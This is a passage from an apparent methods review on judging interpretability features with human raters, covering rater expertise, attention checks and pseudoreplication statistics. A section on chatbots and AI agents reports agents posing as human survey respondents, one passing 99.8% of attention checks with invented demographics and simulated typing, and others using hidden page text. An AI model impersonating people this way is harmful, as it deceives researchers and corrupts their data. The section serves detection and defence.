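The averages could have moved for other reasons. Raters saw which words became more or less likely when the researchers removed a feature, which means little to people who don't know how language models predict text. A lay panel might therefore have rated everything lower or ignored this part of the display. Researchers in this field also know that SAE features are supposed to be easier to interpret than neurons. If some of them could tell which was which from the activation patterns, their expectations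 may have widened the gap. A forced-choice task is less open to this problem, because a rater who expects a feature to be clear still has to find the right answer. It also removes differences in strictness, like the one Chouman and colleagues found between experts and beginners.

Marks and colleagues noticed that these raters, despite their knowledge of networks, often described a feature by topic, such as "text about politics", and ignored grammar, although the correct description might have been "plural nouns". Features that influence verb agreement, for which grammar should matter, scored about 19 points lower than features that influence guesses about professions. Part of that gap may come from raters overlooking grammatical patterns. Linguists might have noticed those patterns, and so might the same researchers with better instructions, which Marks and colleagues suggest testing.

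### Knowledge of the subject

The clearest evidence that subject knowledge can matter comes from topic models. Hoyle and colleagues asked crowdworkers with every question whether they knew most of the words. One topic consisted of words about fungi, including "basidia", "hyphae" and "mycologist". People who knew the words gave it an average rating of 2.6 out of 3, compared with 2.1 from people who did not.

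Ignorance of this kind affects some models more than others. Raters knew the words about 70% of the time for one of the two neural models, but over 90% of the time for the other two models. To see what this can do to a comparison, suppose that two models are equally coherent and that all their topics behave like the fungi topic:

Model with familiar words: 0.9 × 2.6 + 0.1 × 2.1 = 2.55

Model with rare words: 0.7 × 2.6 + 0.3 × 2.1 = 2.45

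The model with rare words scores 0.10 points lower, although raters who knew all the words would see no difference. The average ratings in the real study all lay between 2.5 and 2.8, so a gap of 0.10 is a third of the range. With enough raters, the gap would become statistically significant, and the researchers would conclude that one model is more coherent when it only uses more common words.

The real data support the same conclusion. When Hoyle and colleagues removed the answers of people who did not know the words, the neural model with rare words scored substantially higher on both the ratings and the intruder test. The classical model had scored higher on ratings when everyone was included, so the choice of raters may have determined which model did better on that task.

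Rating a topic probably depends more on knowing its vocabulary than finding an intruder does. One topic from the *New York Times* consisted of abbreviations from company earnings tables, such as "6mo", "otc" and "qtr". Crowdworkers rated it only 1.6 out of 3, yet 77% of them found the intruder. Raters can spot an ordinary word among the abbreviations without knowing what they stand for, but they need to know more to judge how closely the abbreviations are related.

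This evidence has some weaknesses. The figures of 2.1 and 2.6 describe a single topic. Hoyle and colleagues relied on people to report what they knew, and someone who ticks "not familiar" may also be less interested in the task or quicker to give up. People can also know the word "hyphae" without having a mycologist's expertise. Removing the "not familiar" answers only partly solves these problems, because it discards about 30% of the answers for one model and under 10% for the others. Most of the discarded answers will concern the more obscure topics, so the filtered comparison provides less evidence about the topics on which the models differ. Recruiting people who know the subject avoids this problem.

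Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, did so for topics from philosophy of science journals. They recruited ten undergraduate philosophy students with training in the field. Five answered 330 intruder questions, each with four words from a topic and one intruder. Their average agreement was 80.3%, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.688. The other five looked at 467 sets of eight words and decided whether each came from one topic or two. Their average agreement was similar, at 77.1%, but kappa was only 0.270. Kappa was lower partly because raters agree by chance much more often with two possible answers than with five. Prouteau and colleagues also made the second task deliberately hard by mixing the most similar topics.

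Subject training did not make human judgments agree with automatic scores. The method with the highest automatic coherence had the lowest human score, with students finding its intruders only 69% of the time. Hoyle and colleagues had found that automatic scores favour obscure topics, so crowdworkers might disagree with the scores only because they don't know the words. The students' results make this less likely, although undergraduates may not know all the technical terms in decades of specialist journals. Without a lay group that answered the same questions, we also can't tell how much the students' training helped.

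### Specialists who rate features of medical models

Several recent studies asked medical specialists to judge what happens inside medical models. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of 30 SAE features from a system that searches medical texts. For each feature, they read one passage and judged on a four-point scale whether the feature would be active on it. Their average answer was correct for 27 of the 30 passages and had a correlation of 0.81 with the true activations. In the other three cases, the experts judged an active feature to be inactive.

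With 30 passages, the 95% confidence interval for the panel's true accuracy runs from about 74% to 97%. The features also came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so randomly chosen features would probably be harder to match. The 90% is the accuracy of the panel's majority vote, which can be higher than that of its members. If five people are each right 75% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. A single physician reading feature descriptions in a hospital would therefore probably be less accurate than the panel. Because all five raters were medical experts, the result also doesn't show whether a careful lay reader could have matched the descriptions to the passages just as well. That seems possible when a description and its passage use the same medical terms.

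Pathology, the study of diseased tissue, is harder for lay people to judge because most can't read the images. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), experts labelled the cells of an activation atlas, a grid of images that represent a network's typical activation patterns, and could mark a cell as uncertain. The paper reports agreement both with and without the uncertain labels. This is good practice because leaving out the images that experts couldn't identify will usually raise agreement, and those may be the images for which the network's features are incoherent.

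*Towards Cellular-Scale Interpretability in Pathology Foundation Models for Biomarker Assessment* (2025) used eight expert pathologists in its evaluations, all of whom were authors of the paper. They had the necessary subject knowledge, but they may have known what their colleagues hoped to find. This overlap is hard to avoid when specialists are scarce and expect authorship for their time. A sensible safeguard would be to add two or three outside pathologists and check whether they give similar answers.

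Even good specialists sometimes disagree. The dataset *PathoGaze1.0* (2025) contains ten readers' diagnoses of the same 60 slides, so it concerns ordinary diagnosis rather than features. On average, two readers gave the same diagnosis 75.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.555. Kappa was 0.770 for normal slides and slides with large metastases, but 0.382 for normal slides and slides with small metastases. If a network has a feature for small metastases, specialists may disagree about it because the tissue is hard to read, even if the feature is coherent. To tell whether disagreement comes from the tissue or the feature, a researcher could ask the same specialists to diagnose the tissue and rate the feature, then check whether they disagree about the same images.

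### Choosing between lay raters and specialists

Borowski and colleagues argue that an explanation should be useful to anyone affected by an algorithm's decision, not only experts. If that is the goal, lay people are the right raters, and a feature that only a specialist can understand has to some extent failed. Lay raters are also much easier to find in large numbers. The study with 260 Mechanical Turk workers cost $447, not counting pilot experiments. With a large panel, the result depends less on who took part, whereas one unusually strict physician can noticeably change the result of a panel of five.

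But a larger panel doesn't help if its members all lack the same knowledge. A thousand people who don't know the word "hyphae" would still rate the fungi topic about 2.1. A lay panel can therefore show that most people don't see what a feature's examples have in common, but not that the examples have nothing in common.

This matters for SAEs because their features cover whatever is in the training text, including computer code, chemistry and foreign languages. Most people can recognise a feature for Arabic script, but they would need to read Arabic to recognise a feature for one of its verb forms. A larger dictionary will probably contain more of these specialised features, so a lay panel could rate it as less coherent than a smaller one for the same reason that crowdworkers marked down the model with rare words.

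Specialists may err in a different way, by reading too much into the passages. A physician who looks at five passages about different patients may think of a diagnosis that connects them, when the network is responding to something as simple as a drug name. Coherence ratings don't reveal this mistake. Tasks with a correct answer reveal it more often, because a rater with the wrong idea about the feature will make wrong predictions on new passages.

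The choice of raters should depend on what the researchers claim. Researchers who say that their features will help radiologists need enough radiologists as raters to measure how much they disagree. For features of general text, lay raters are a reasonable default if the researchers ask about familiarity with each question, as Hoyle and colleagues did, and report whether it differs between methods. If familiarity does differ, a few specialists can answer the same questions for a random subset of each method's features. The researchers should then check whether the gap between the methods is the same for both groups of raters, since specialists may well score higher on every method.

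## Attention checks and careless or automated answers

A large lay panel will include some people who aren't trying. Crowdworkers usually earn a fixed fee per task, so those who click at random earn more per hour than those who study the examples. Low scores alone don't identify them, because a rater who finds 20% of the intruders may be guessing or may have been given incoherent features. Researchers therefore add attention checks, which are questions or rules meant to separate careless raters from honest ones.

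### Kinds of check

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues set five criteria before collecting data, and analysed data only from workers who met all five. Each Mechanical Turk worker answered 18 main trials mixed with three catch trials (questions with an obvious answer). Four groups of workers saw different kinds of reference image, and a fifth group saw none.

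| Criterion | Groups with reference images | Group without |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | All four trials in a set correct, within five attempts | No such rule |
| Catch trials | At least two of three correct | Same |
| Variety of answers | At least one answer on the less-used side | Same |
| Time on instructions | At least 20 seconds | At least 15 seconds |
| Total time | 90 to 900 seconds | 40 to 900 seconds |

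Workers got feedback during practice but not afterwards. The analysis covers 250 of the 323 workers, so the criteria probably removed most or all of the other 73 (23%). When a worker failed, the researchers posted the same task again. They paid everyone who finished.

Catch trials need a right answer, which a rating task does not have. Hoyle and colleagues instead mixed 16 deliberately bad topics, made of random, unrelated words, into their rating task. Raters who call such a list "very related" are either not reading or giving everything a high score. Researchers evaluating features could do the same with snippets that activate five unrelated features.

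Another option is to ask for the same information twice. In a laboratory test described in *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025), students gave their age at the start of a survey and their date of birth at the end. Repeating a question about a feature is riskier because honest raters who see no pattern will guess both times and often contradict themselves, so only easy questions are suitable to repeat.

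### What a check catches

With two options, a rater who guesses has a 1 in 8 chance of getting all three catch trials right and a 3 in 8 chance of getting exactly two right. The "two of three" rule therefore lets half of all guessers through. In an intruder test with five options, the same rule lets through only 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%. The last column below shows how often a careful rater passes, assuming 95% accuracy on catch trials.

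| Rule | Guesser passes, two options | Guesser passes, five options | Careful rater passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 50% | 10% | 99% |
| Three of three | 12.5% | 0.8% | 86% |
| Five of six | 11% | 0.2% | 97% |

Requiring a perfect score on three catch trials excludes one careful rater in seven. Adding catch trials and allowing one mistake is better, although each extra trial takes time that raters could spend on a real feature.

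The practice rule used by Zimmermann and colleagues was stricter than their catch trials. A guesser has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four practice trials right, and a 28% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts. About 14% of guessers would pass both checks. The variety rule stops workers who always choose the same side, but hardly affects those who click at random, since they will almost certainly use both sides. The time limits were lenient. Workers shown reference images took 397 seconds on average, and a guesser could finish in a quarter of that time and still pass.

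All these rules work best against people who never pay attention. Someone who guesses on half the questions and gets the rest right has 75% accuracy on two-option catch trials, and passes the "two of three" rule 84% of the time.

### What carelessness costs

If a share g of the answers are guesses, and guessing scores c, a method with a true score of p will get a measured score of

(1 − g) × p + g × c

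When the share of guessed answers, g, is the same for both methods, guessing adds the same amount to each score, and the difference between the methods is multiplied by 1 − g. Suppose the true scores in a five-option intruder test are 70% and 60%. If 20% of the answers are guesses, the measured scores are 60% and 52%, so the gap falls from 10 points to 8.

The sample needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of the gap, so it grows by roughly 1/(1 − g)².

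| Share of guesses | Remaining part of the gap | Extra data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 11% |
| 10% | 90% | 23% |
| 20% | 80% | 56% |
| 40% | 60% | 178% |

The hypothetical study with 100 features per method had a 32% chance of finding the 10-point difference. If 20% of the answers are guesses, that chance drops to about 21%.

Guessing does more harm if it is more common for one method than for the other. Suppose two methods both have a true score of 70%, but 10% of the answers for one and 20% for the other are guesses, which are correct 20% of the time. The measured scores are then 65% and 60%. Collecting more data doesn't remove this false gap of 5 points, and makes it more likely to be statistically significant. The gap can arise when different people rate each method, or when one method's examples are longer and more tiring to read. Giving every rater features from both methods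 in random order prevents the first problem but not the second.

### How exclusion can distort a comparison

Removing careless raters is worthwhile only if the check is accurate enough. Suppose researchers pay 100 raters, 20 of whom guess throughout. Without exclusions, their answers contain about as much information about the gap as those of 64 careful raters (100 × 0.8²). If h careful raters and b guessers remain after exclusion, the equivalent number is h²/(h + b), which must exceed 64 for the check to help.

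A five-option check that removes 18 guessers and 4 careful raters leaves the equivalent of 74 careful raters, a clear gain. A two-option check that removes 10 guessers and 4 careful raters leaves the equivalent of 67. If it removes 8 careful raters instead of 4, it leaves the equivalent of 63, which is slightly worse than using no check. Researchers can also keep everyone and use statistical models of rater error to give less weight to raters who seem unreliable.

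Exclusion rules can also create false positives if researchers choose them after seeing the results. A researcher might try removing the fastest 5% of raters, then the fastest 10%, then everyone who missed a catch trial, and report the version with a significant difference. Each version has a 5% chance of a false positive, so five independent attempts would have a 23% chance of at least one. Attempts on the same data overlap heavily, so the actual chance would be lower, but still above 5%. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the rules in advance, as Zimmermann and colleagues did.

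Their rules were less strict for the group without reference images, which did not have to pass the practice trials because those trials had no obvious answer without the references. A guesser therefore had a 50% chance of getting into that group's data, compared with 14% in the other groups. Suppose 20% of the workers who started in each group were guessers and all the others passed. Guessers would then make up 11% of the analysed workers in the group without references and 3% in the others. If careful workers scored 67% in every group, the measured scores would be 65.1% without references and 66.4% with them. This difference of about 1 point can't explain the real gap of 6 to 8 points, but it could matter in a comparison of two similar methods.

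The most damaging exclusion rule removes raters who perform poorly on the features under test. For example, suppose each rater answers ten intruder questions about one method's features, and the researchers discard anyone with fewer than four correct answers. All the raters are careful, and they find the intruder 65% of the time for method A and 45% for method B.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
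| True score | 65% | 45% |
| Careful raters removed | 3% | 27% |
| Score after exclusion | 66% | 52% |

The rule mostly removes people who had trouble with B's features, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. Catch trials that use each method's own examples can have a weaker version of the same effect, because honest raters will fail more often when those examples are unhelpful. A safer design uses the same catch trials for every method, taken from features outside the comparison. Researchers should also report how many raters they removed for each method and whether including them changes the result.

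### Differences between platforms

In a pilot test, Hoyle and colleagues found that workers on Prolific agreed with each other more than workers on Mechanical Turk did, and they used Prolific for the main study. They give no figures for the difference. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* compared five sources of participants and also found better results on Prolific than on Mechanical Turk. People on Prolific and CloudResearch passed attention checks and followed instructions more often than people on Mechanical Turk, people recruited through the survey company Qualtrics, or undergraduates.

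Some bad answers come from people who are trying but can't read the questions well. Litman, a researcher quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, found that many apparent bots were people abroad with little English who took surveys for money, and that people were buying and selling Mechanical Turk worker accounts. Restricting a task to English-speaking countries, as Zimmermann and colleagues did, therefore doesn't guarantee that raters can read English. This matters more for features of language models than for features of image networks. A catch trial for text features should be about as hard to read as the real questions, or these raters will pass it.

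### Chatbots and AI agents

Attention checks rely on the assumption that anyone who answers correctly is a person paying attention. Language models have made this assumption unsafe, because some people get help from a chatbot with some answers and others hand the whole study to an AI agent, a program that operates the browser itself. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*.

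Estimates of how common automated answers are vary with the platform and the detection method. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) recorded copying and pasting in a survey about drones in the summer of 2025. Participants were suspected of using a chatbot if they copied a question and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) looked for agents with five tests first tried on 211 people in person. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a preprint funded by Prolific, used Prolific's own detection tool.

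| Study | Mechanical Turk | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin, suspected chatbot use | 84% | 8% (Prolific) |
| Zhang and colleagues, failed at least one of five tests | 41% | 6% (Prolific) to 20% (Qualtrics) |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, flagged by the tool | about 16% | under 1% (12 companies combined) |

Xu and Malkin sampled about 50 people per platform, so their 8% for Prolific is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 19%. Zhang and colleagues found that 2.4% of the people they tested in person also failed, and that the rate on Prolific was not significantly higher. Some people online may also have failed because they pasted text or looked up answers, without using an agent.

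The very low figures in the Prolific-funded preprint are harder to assess. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the tool caught all 125 AI-completed surveys and wrongly flagged none of 124 human ones. But the study recruited people with high approval ratings, and outside researchers cannot test the tool. The flagged answers were also poor, unlike those of modern chatbots, which suggests that they came from old-fashioned scripts. Still, all three studies found far more suspicious answers on Mechanical Turk than elsewhere. Many earlier feature evaluations used raters from Mechanical Turk, but it stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

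Ordinary attention checks do little to stop AI agents. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that passed 99.8% of standard checks in 6,000 trials. It gave itself a consistent age, income and education, and typed its answers one key at a time with plausible typos. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing the checks in a survey is much easier than maintaining a credible account on a platform that monitors its members. Two of them have worked for or advised Prolific, but the objection is reasonable, and the low failure rates on some platforms support it. However, it concerns how many agents get into a study, not whether attention checks would catch them once they do.

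Agents can answer some image questions without seeing the images. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, gave a survey with image questions to three small language models that could not see images. The models passed the attention checks in every run, because file names and hidden descriptions in the page's code revealed what the pictures showed. When the researchers replaced these with meaningless labels, performance on the image check fell towards the 50% expected from guessing, but a model that could see the images still did well. Anyone who evaluates image features online should therefore make sure that file names don't reveal the channel, the object or the correct answer. However, meaningless descriptions also exclude blind participants who use screen readers.

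### What automated answers do to a comparison

AI agents may be good at finding intruders, so their answers need not pull scores towards guessing. Instead, they mix the judgments of a language model with those of people. If agents supply a share a of the answers for both methods, then

measured gap = (1 − a) × human gap + a × AI gap

Suppose people find both methods equally coherent, while agents score 10 points higher on method A than on method B. If agents give 20% of the answers, A will appear 2 points better. Agreement between raters may even rise, because copies of the same model tend to give similar answers. Researchers who use such data to check an automatic score would partly be comparing one language model with another.

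People who use chatbots may behave more like ordinary careless raters when a question only requires a click. Xu and Malkin included a multiple-choice comprehension question that current chatbots answer correctly. Only 67% of suspected chatbot users got it right, compared with 91% of other participants. Xu and Malkin think the suspected users had a chatbot write their text answers and clicked through the other questions themselves. If so, catch trials would still remove many of them from an intruder test. Minimum time requirements probably would not, since suspected users took longer than other participants (median 607 seconds against 372), though the difference was not significant.

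### Countermeasures that researchers have tested

Asking people not to use AI takes little effort. When Xu and Malkin did so on Prolific, suspected use fell from 8% to zero, but with 50 people in each group the difference was far from statistically significant. The request had a clearer effect on AI agents. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude completed 17 of 30 attempts at the survey without the request and refused all 30 with it. Perplexity's agent still completed 7 of 30 with the request. Newer agents may behave differently, and people can tell an agent to ignore such requests.

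Blocking copy and paste worked less well. On Mechanical Turk, suspected chatbot use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Some participants apparently disabled the block.

The five tests that Zhang and colleagues recommend rely on differences between how agents and people behave. One measures typing rhythm and pasting, and another checks for knowledge that few people have. Two use instructions in transparent text, which agents read but people don't see. The last is Google's reCAPTCHA, which scores how human a visitor's behaviour looks. The tests caught every agent that outside experts had built without seeing the survey, but missed one whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them. That agent cost $6.23 per survey, for a payment of $1, but falling prices could make such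 agents profitable. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise researchers to keep varying their tests.

The most effective single test relied on typing, but most feature evaluations require only clicks. For a handful of features, researchers could ask raters to describe in a few words what the examples have in common. This would give the test typing to measure and show whether the rater understood the task.

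Other tests need a trial on both people and current agents before researchers rely on them. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* asks people to read a hidden value in a moving display, and 181 of 182 Prolific participants managed it, in about 11 seconds on average. The test is easy for people, but it is useful only while agents continue to fail it. Detectors that examine only the answers are weaker, and in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) they identified surveys completed by agents only about as well as guessing. Combining four behavioural cues across all of a respondent's answers raised a standard accuracy measure from 0.61 to 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The combined cues may help researchers decide which respondents to check more closely, but they would produce too many errors if used to exclude respondents automatically.

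*The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) suggests recruiting in two stages. Researchers first run a short study with many people, then invite only those who answered well to take part in the main study. For features, the short study could consist of easy intruder questions and a written description. Because raters are selected before they see the features under comparison, the selection cannot favour one method by removing people who found its features hard. The remaining raters will probably be better than average at the task, so their scores would overstate how well the general public understands the features.

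## Why many answers about few features mislead

Even careful raters can make one method look better than another when it isn't, if researchers ask them about too few features. An unusual feature, picked by chance, affects every answer about it. Researchers who collect thousands of answers about a few features, and treat the number of answers rather than the number of features as their sample size, will therefore greatly overestimate how precisely they have measured the gap between two methods.

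### Two equal methods and a false winner

Suppose methods A and B are equally good. Half of each method's features are coherent, and raters find the intruder in these 85% of the time. The other half are incoherent, so raters guess among six options and get 1 in 6 right. Both methods therefore have a true score of 50.8%. Researchers draw 50 features at random from each method and collect 25 judgments per feature, or 1,250 per method.

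If they pool the answers and treat them as independent, they will calculate the standard error of the gap as

√(2 × 0.508 × 0.492 / 1,250) = 0.020

or 2.0 percentage points. A one-sided 5% test, which asks only whether A is better than B, calls the gap significant if it exceeds 1.645 standard errors. A therefore has to lead by 3.3 points.

Chance differences in which features are sampled can easily produce such a lead on their own. Each extra coherent feature in a sample raises the method's expected score by (0.85 − 0.17)/50, or about 1.4 points. If A's sample contains 27 coherent features and B's contains 24, A should lead by about 4 points. A will have at least three more coherent features than B about 31% of the time. With the randomness of the answers included, the pooled test gives a significant result in A's favor about 32% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A two-sided test,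 which can also favor B, gives a significant result 57% of the time.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

With F features per method, R raters who each judge both methods, and J judgments per feature, the variance of the measured gap is

2σ²(feature)/F + 2σ²(method-by-rater)/R + 2σ²(residual)/(F·J)

Its square root is the standard error. The factor of 2 appears because both methods contribute uncertainty. The formula follows from one that Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) give in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* for psychology experiments in which every participant sees both conditions but each item belongs to only one. They write the rater part as 4σ²/R because they code the conditions as +1 and −1, which puts σ² on a different scale.

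σ²(feature) is the between-feature variance. In the example, every feature lies 0.342 above or below the average, so the variance is 0.342², or 0.117. Only F appears below it in the formula. Extra judgments tell researchers more about the 50 features they drew, but they can't tell them whether those 50 were a lucky draw.

σ²(method-by-rater) measures how much individual raters favour one method after allowing for their general strictness. A rater who knows a lot of chemistry might do better on a method that finds many chemical features, for example. General strictness would add to the rater part only if different people judged each method.

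σ²(residual) covers the randomness of single answers, including a rater's individual reaction to a particular feature. For answers that are right or wrong, it is the average of p(1 − p) over the features' true scores p, or 0.133 in the example. Extra judgments and extra features both reduce this part.

The example has no method-by-rater variance, so the standard error is

√(2 × 0.117/50 + 2 × 0.133/1,250) = √(0.00467 + 0.00021) = 0.070

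or 7.0 points, three and a half times the pooled figure. About 96% of the variance comes from the draw of features. The table shows what happens if the researchers keep their 50 features per method and collect more or fewer judgments.

| Judgments per feature | Standard error from pooling | Correct standard error | False positives in a one-sided 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 points | 10.0 points | 5% |
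| 5 | 4.5 points | 7.6 points | 17% |
| 25 | 2.0 points | 7.0 points | 32% |
| 100 | 1.0 point | 6.9 points | 41% |

Collecting more judgments about the same features makes the pooled test worse. The correct standard error hardly falls after the first few judgments, while the pooled one keeps shrinking, so smaller and smaller chance differences due to which features were sampled come out as significant.

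Extra judgments of the same features also add little statistical power to a correct analysis. Judd and colleagues point out that if the number of items is fixed, adding participants usually raises power only to a limit below 100%. If A were really 10 points better than B in the example and the between-feature variance stayed the same, a correct two-sided test would have 30% power with 25 judgments per feature and 31% with an unlimited number.

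Differences between raters add the most uncertainty when there are few raters. If raters' individual advantages with a method have a standard deviation of 5 points, they add 1.4 points of uncertainty with 25 raters and 2.2 points with ten. With a single rater, they add 7.1 points, as much as everything else in the example combined. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that p-values rose when the analysis accounted for the same people rating many items. For one dataset and one error measure, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100.

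If all 25 raters answer the same question about a feature, luck in the choice of question becomes part of the feature variance. Giving each rater a fresh set of examples moves that luck into the residual variance, where more judgments do reduce its effect.

### The design effect

The design effect is the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an average. To derive it, write V for the between-feature variance and N for the residual variance, and leave out the rater part. The average of J answers about one randomly drawn feature has variance V + N/J. If the answers were independent, the variance would be (V + N)/J. Dividing the first by the second gives

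(J·V + N) / (V + N) = 1 + (J − 1) × V/(V + N)

The fraction V/(V + N) is the intraclass correlation. In the example it is 0.117/0.250, or 0.47, so the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.47, or about 12. The 1,250 answers per method therefore contain only as much information about the method as 102 answers about 102 different features.

*GYROval* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of cultural values in language models, traces the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Survey researchers face the same problem when they interview many people in a few villages. The paper also cites the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert, who called pooling repeated measurements from one unit "sacrificial pseudoreplication".

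Real features may be less sharply divided than those in the example. For Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, V was roughly 0.053 and N roughly 0.175, which gives an intraclass correlation of 0.23. With 25 judgments per feature, the design effect would be 6.6, and a one-sided pooled test would still produce false positives 26% of the time.

The intraclass correlation is also a measure of agreement between raters, so raters can agree very well in a study that estimates the difference between methods imprecisely. Large differences between features raise the correlation, but they also make a method's average depend heavily on which features the researchers sampled.

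In two hypothetical pairs of methods, each method has an average score of 51%, with 50 features and 25 judgments per feature. One pair has features that are either clear or hopeless, as in the example, while the other has only middling features, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points.

| | Clear or hopeless features | Middling features |
|---|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation | 0.47 | 0.04 |
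| Design effect | 12 | 2 |
| Standard error of the gap | 7.0 points | 2.8 points |

A reader who saw only the correlations would probably trust the study whose features are either clear or hopeless and dismiss the other, although the other measures the gap two and a half times as precisely. High agreement therefore does not make up for having few features. Low agreement can also come from careless raters, so it is not a good sign in itself.

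### Fixed and random features

Statisticians treat features as fixed if their conclusions concern only the features in the study, and as random if those features represent others the researchers could have drawn. In 1973 the psycholinguist Herbert Clark published a paper on "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", in which researchers test a sample of people on a sample of words but calculate significance as if they had sampled only the people. On his research page, *Common ground, grounding, and collaboration*, Clark writes that this leads to claims that are "not just false but often wildly exaggerated".

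Researchers who don't pool answers can still make the same mistake. They may average each rater's answers over all the features of a method and then test whether the gap between methods is consistent across raters. This test shows only whether other raters would find the same gap for the same features. The margins that Borowski and colleagues calculated from ten participants' averages have the same limitation.

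Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, illustrate the difference with two possible titles for a brain-imaging paper. In the first, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the second, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. A standard analysis supports only the first title, though most researchers would prefer the second. Of 100 experiments they reviewed, 63 used several stimuli in a way that called for generalizing to new ones, and they knew of no brain-imaging study that had treated both people and stimuli as random.

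Their simulations show the same pattern as the table of false positives above. With moderate variation between stimuli, 16 participants and 64 stimuli, taking the stimuli into account reduced the standardized effect (the effect divided by its uncertainty) by an average of 17%. With 64 participants and 16 stimuli, it fell by 67%. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found that in extreme cases the false-positive rate could be at least ten times the intended rate.

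Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) argue in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* that researchers have misunderstood Clark's criticism and that it does not apply to every experiment. In seminar slides on this argument, Schuurman (2011) explains that Clark assumed items were drawn randomly and independently for each condition. Experimenters often match the items in the two conditions for length and frequency, or use every item in both conditions with different people, and both practices greatly reduce the bias. The objection is a good one for carefully matched words, but it hardly applies to a study that draws 50 features at random from each of two dictionaries.

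Treating features as fixed is right when researchers have rated every feature of two particular models and claim nothing beyond those models. This is realistic for topic models, which may have only 50 topics. No features are sampled in this case, so the feature part of the variance disappears. In the example, the standard error would be 1.5 points, so the pooled figure of 2.0 would be slightly too large.

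If researchers rate a random share s of the features in each dictionary and want to compare only those two dictionaries, they can multiply the feature part by 1 − s. Rating 50 of 100 features would halve that part, but rating 50 of 4,096 would reduce it by about 1%, so the correction makes no practical difference for most SAEs.

Most papers claim more than this, because readers choosing a method will train a new dictionary with new features. For replications, *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends drawing new stimuli, and often more of them, as well as new participants. A replication that shows new raters the same 50 features could reproduce a result that arose by chance from the choice of features.

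### Training runs as a further level

For a claim that also covers other training runs, the formula needs one more part. With T runs per method and F features from each run, the variance of the gap becomes

2σ²(run)/T + 2σ²(feature)/(T·F) + 2σ²(method-by-rater)/R + 2σ²(residual)/(T·F·J)

Here σ²(run) is the variance in average coherence across dictionaries from the same method. Nobody seems to have measured it with human raters, so we will assume a standard deviation of 3 points and keep the other values from the example.

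| Design for each method | Answers per method | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run, 50 features | 1,250 | 8.2 points |
| 5 runs, 10 features from each | 1,250 | 7.2 points |
| 1 run, 1,000 features | 25,000 | 4.5 points |

With one run per method, the standard error cannot fall below 4.2 points, however many features the researchers add. They also can't estimate the variance between runs, σ²(run), from their data. Spreading the same features over several runs requires more training but no more rating time.

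Eshima, Imai and Sasaki (2020), in *Keyword Assisted Topic Models*, trained several of their topic models five times from different starting points and showed the top words from the run with the median classification accuracy. This avoids presenting an unusually good or bad run, but it doesn't measure how much coherence varies between runs. Measuring that would require showing raters topics from several runs.

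### Averaging and resampling by feature

The simplest remedy is to calculate the share of correct answers for each feature and then compare the 50 averages from A with the 50 from B in a t-test. The spread of these averages reflects both differences between features and randomness in the answers, so it gives the right standard error without a separate estimate of each variance. In the example, the averages have a standard deviation of 0.349, which again gives a standard error of √(2 × 0.349²/50), or 7.0 points. The one-sided test now requires a lead of about 11.6 points instead of 3.3, and its false-positive rate returns to about 5%.

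Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a closely related method, clustered standard errors, for language model tests in which several questions concern the same passage. The method allows for any amount of correlation among the answers in each group of related questions. If the answers in a group are perfectly correlated, the group counts as one observation, and if they are uncorrelated, the result is the usual standard error. In his examples, clustering made the standard error up to three times as large.

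Another option is to resample whole features, a form of the bootstrap. A computer draws 50 of A's features at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all 25 answers about each one. It does the same for B and calculates the gap. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps form an approximate confidence interval. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples groups this way. Resampling individual answers instead would break up the groups and reproduce the pooled error.

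These methods need a reasonable number of features. According to *GYROval*, clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups, and a common rule is to have about 50. With 11 to 20 groups, a test that should have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also questions clustered standard errors in small samples and favours a Bayesian model of the groups. A t-test on feature averages is less vulnerable if every feature has the same number of judgments, because the t distribution allows for small samples.

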